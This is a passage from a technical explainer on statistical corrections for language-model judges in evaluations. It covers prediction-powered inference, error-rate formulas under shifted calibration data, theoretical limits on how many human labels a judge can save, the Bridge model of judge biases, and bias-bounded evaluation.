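*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies the method to another case where people label the parts but the score is for the whole. For each search query, people or a judge decide which of the top four results are relevant, and the query's score is the share that are. With 30 queries labelled by people, the standard error of the average score was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more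 queries by hand would have. The first 3,000 of those queries gave nearly all of the reduction. The method assumes that the judge's probabilities for the results of one query are independent, which could also fail for chunks of one document.

### When the calibration texts are different

A correction measured on one set of written work can make the scores on another less accurate. A judge that uses too narrow a range of marks might mark a strong class 4.3 points too low on average and a weak class 4.3 points too high. Adding the strong class's 4.3-point correction to the weak class's scores would double their average error.

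The error-rate formula for pass-or-fail verdicts can handle this kind of difference. Suppose 75% of the calibration texts are good and the judge has the same error rates as before, q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9. It also passes 75% of the calibration texts, so the mean gap is zero. In a new collection where half the texts are good, it passes 60%. Prediction-powered inference would leave the estimate at 60%, while the error-rate formula gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by simulation, changing the share of good texts in the calibration sample while keeping the judge's error rates fixed.

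But the error rates can change too. Suppose the new texts are heavily padded and the judge now passes half of the bad ones instead of 30%. If half the collection is good, the judge passes 70% of it, and the formula with the old error rates estimates that 67% is good. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that this can happen even when the writing task stays the same, because a new writer or model may write in a style that the judge scores differently. It recommends having people score some of the new texts and checking that the average gap between their scores and the corrected judge scores is close to zero. If it isn't, evaluators should recalibrate the judge or avoid reporting an absolute score.

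Correcting each kind of text separately helps if the new collection contains the same kinds as the calibration sample but in different proportions. At Manchester Metropolitan University, model scores were 1.4 points too low on essays and 6.0 points too low on reports, so a calibration sample with equal numbers of both would suggest adding 3.7 points. For a collection that is 90% essays, the right correction to the average is 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 6.0 ≈ 1.9 points.

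*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) develops this idea for comparisons between two texts. It treats each bias as an error in the judge's confidence within a group, such as pairs in which one answer is much longer, and adjusts the judge until its average error in every group is small. Correcting by group assumes that the judge treats texts within a group similarly, and requires enough human scores for each group.

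### How many human labels a judge can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on what any such correction can achieve. For pass-or-fail verdicts, an unbiased method that uses only the judge's and humans' verdicts can make an estimate from n human labels at most as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit when the number of judge verdicts is unlimited.

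They then consider a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates, which they define as agreeing with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good. They prove that ρ² is then at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't change this. Suppose 90% of a model's texts are good. A judge that passes every text agrees with people 90% of the time but saves no human labels, because its verdicts contain no information about which texts are good. A judge that fails all the bad texts and 11% of the good ones also agrees with people 90% of the time, but it can make each human label as useful as up to 1.8 labels without the judge.

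In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that a model judge could at best reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. They add that earlier uses of prediction-powered inference rarely increased the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of 1.5. The judges they tested are now old, but the limit still applies to a better judge if the models it evaluates have improved as much.

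Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than writing. Checking whether a report gives a source for each claim is easier than writing the report, so a judge might do the checking much more reliably than the model did the writing. Savings can also be larger for numeric scores that correlate highly with human scores. If the relation between human and judge scores is roughly a straight line, the limit is 1/(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 2.8 for a correlation of 0.8, but only 1.3 for a correlation of 0.47.

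### Which correction is most precise

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) compares these corrections directly. It proves that for pass-or-fail verdicts with a random calibration sample, prediction-powered inference with the best weight λ is as precise as any standard method can be in large samples. Maximum likelihood, which finds the share of good texts and the error rates that best fit all the data, is equally precise. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 is less precise, and the error-rate formula is the least precise.

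They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and the methods could use people's votes for only 10% of the comparisons. The table shows the average width of the 90% intervals for the share of votes that one model won, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
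| Best weight, or maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Error-rate formula | 0.76–0.96 |

The error-rate formula gives intervals too wide to be of nearly any use. The judges were weak, with q₀ + q₁ between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1. Applying the usual formula to the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so even the best corrections apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed here.

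The choice between the methods therefore depends on the calibration sample. If it is a random sample of the texts in question, prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen weight is better. If it comes from a collection with a different share of good texts, but the judge's error rates are probably the same in both, the error-rate formula is safer, though its result is useful only if the judge is accurate.

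Numeric scores leave more room for improvement, because the relation between judge and human scores may be curved. A judge's 8 might correspond to a human 7.5 on average, and its 6 to a human 4. Chen and colleagues show that the most precise method is to estimate the average human score for each judge score, then apply the same correction for the remaining gap. In their simulations, this narrowed the intervals when the relation was strongly curved and made no difference when it was straight. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' scores with workers' own ratings, found no consistent gain in precision from the extra step, and only a small gain from using the judge at all.

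With very few human labels, accepting a little bias to reduce variance can be worthwhile. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of failures by maximum likelihood but keeps the judge's error rates within ranges calculated from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% in a version that treats texts separately according to the judge's confidence. If the true error rates lie outside the ranges, the estimate is biased.

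### Bridge: a model of human and machine ratings

The corrections for averages do not say which texts the judge got wrong. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, try to correct individual ratings with a statistical model called Bridge. It assumes that each text has a hidden human score, Zʰ, on a continuous scale. The judge's hidden score is

Zˡ = βZʰ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …,

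where the x's are measured features of the text, such as its length or the amount of bold type. The higher a hidden score, the more likely a high rating becomes.

Suppose β is 0.8 and bold type adds 0.4 to the judge's hidden score. If two texts both have a hidden judge score of 2.0 but only one uses bold type, their hidden human scores are (2.0 − 0.4)/0.8 = 2.0 for the text with bold type and 2.0/0.8 = 2.5 for the other.

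To fit the model, the program first finds the judge's probability of giving each rating, either from the judge's token probabilities or by asking it many times. The program then converts these probabilities into the judge's hidden score. Finally, it finds the values of β and the γ's that best predict the human ratings.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges, including GPT-4.1, on two collections of chatbot answers with human ratings or preferences. With 20 to 320 human labels and no text features, Bridge predicted the human labels better on average than the judges' own probabilities did. The improvement therefore came from correcting how the judges used the scale, and adding text features helped much less.

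The features are more useful for finding out how judges differ from people. On both collections, all six judges valued length less than people did. Several judges in the padding experiments favoured the longer of two answers with similar content, but the results are compatible because Bridge compares judges with people, who may favour long answers even more. Compared with the people who voted on Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave more credit for bold type and less for creative and engaging answers.

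Maia Polo and colleagues caution that these estimates are associations and can mislead if the statistical model is wrong or leaves out an important feature. The equation for Zˡ has no random term, so it assumes that β and the measured features explain every systematic difference between the judge and people. If a judge misreads one unusual report for a reason that no feature captures, Bridge will not correct its score.

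Another approach adjusts the model's scores to match the whole distribution of human scores, not just their mean and spread. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that individual texts can still be scored badly even when the distributions match perfectly, so the method is suitable for estimating how many texts in a collection deserve each score, but not for marking a particular text.

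### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a method that needs no human scores. It limits how much a measured bias, such as a preference for certain formatting, can change the judge's scores:

1. Make changes to the texts that shouldn't affect their quality, such as new formatting, and measure how much the scores typically move.
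2. Pull all the scores towards a central value, which also reduces these movements.
3. Add random noise to the scores, up to a limit that the method calculates.

The guarantee is that a random change of the same kind has a probability of at most δ of moving the final scores by more than a chosen amount τ. Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on answers to 500 difficult chatbot questions, with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. Correlations between the final and original scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.99.

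The guarantee comes mainly from pulling the scores together, and the noise matters less than the description suggests. The proof sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, and Feuer and colleagues note that less noise gives more useful scores. For the proof to apply with these settings, the typical movement must be below τ√(δ/2) = 0.5 × √0.005 ≈ 0.035 points. If new formatting moves a judge's scores by 0.35 points, the method would have to shrink all differences between scores at least tenfold, so a gap of 2 points between a good text and a poor one would become 0.2 or less. Formatting would still have as much influence relative to quality as before.

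The guarantee also covers only biases that someone has measured and unknown biases whose effect is no larger. A judge that scored every text two points too high but ignored formatting would satisfy it. The method can therefore limit how much an author gains by reformatting a report, but it cannot bring the average score closer to the true one. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that they make no claim about accuracy.
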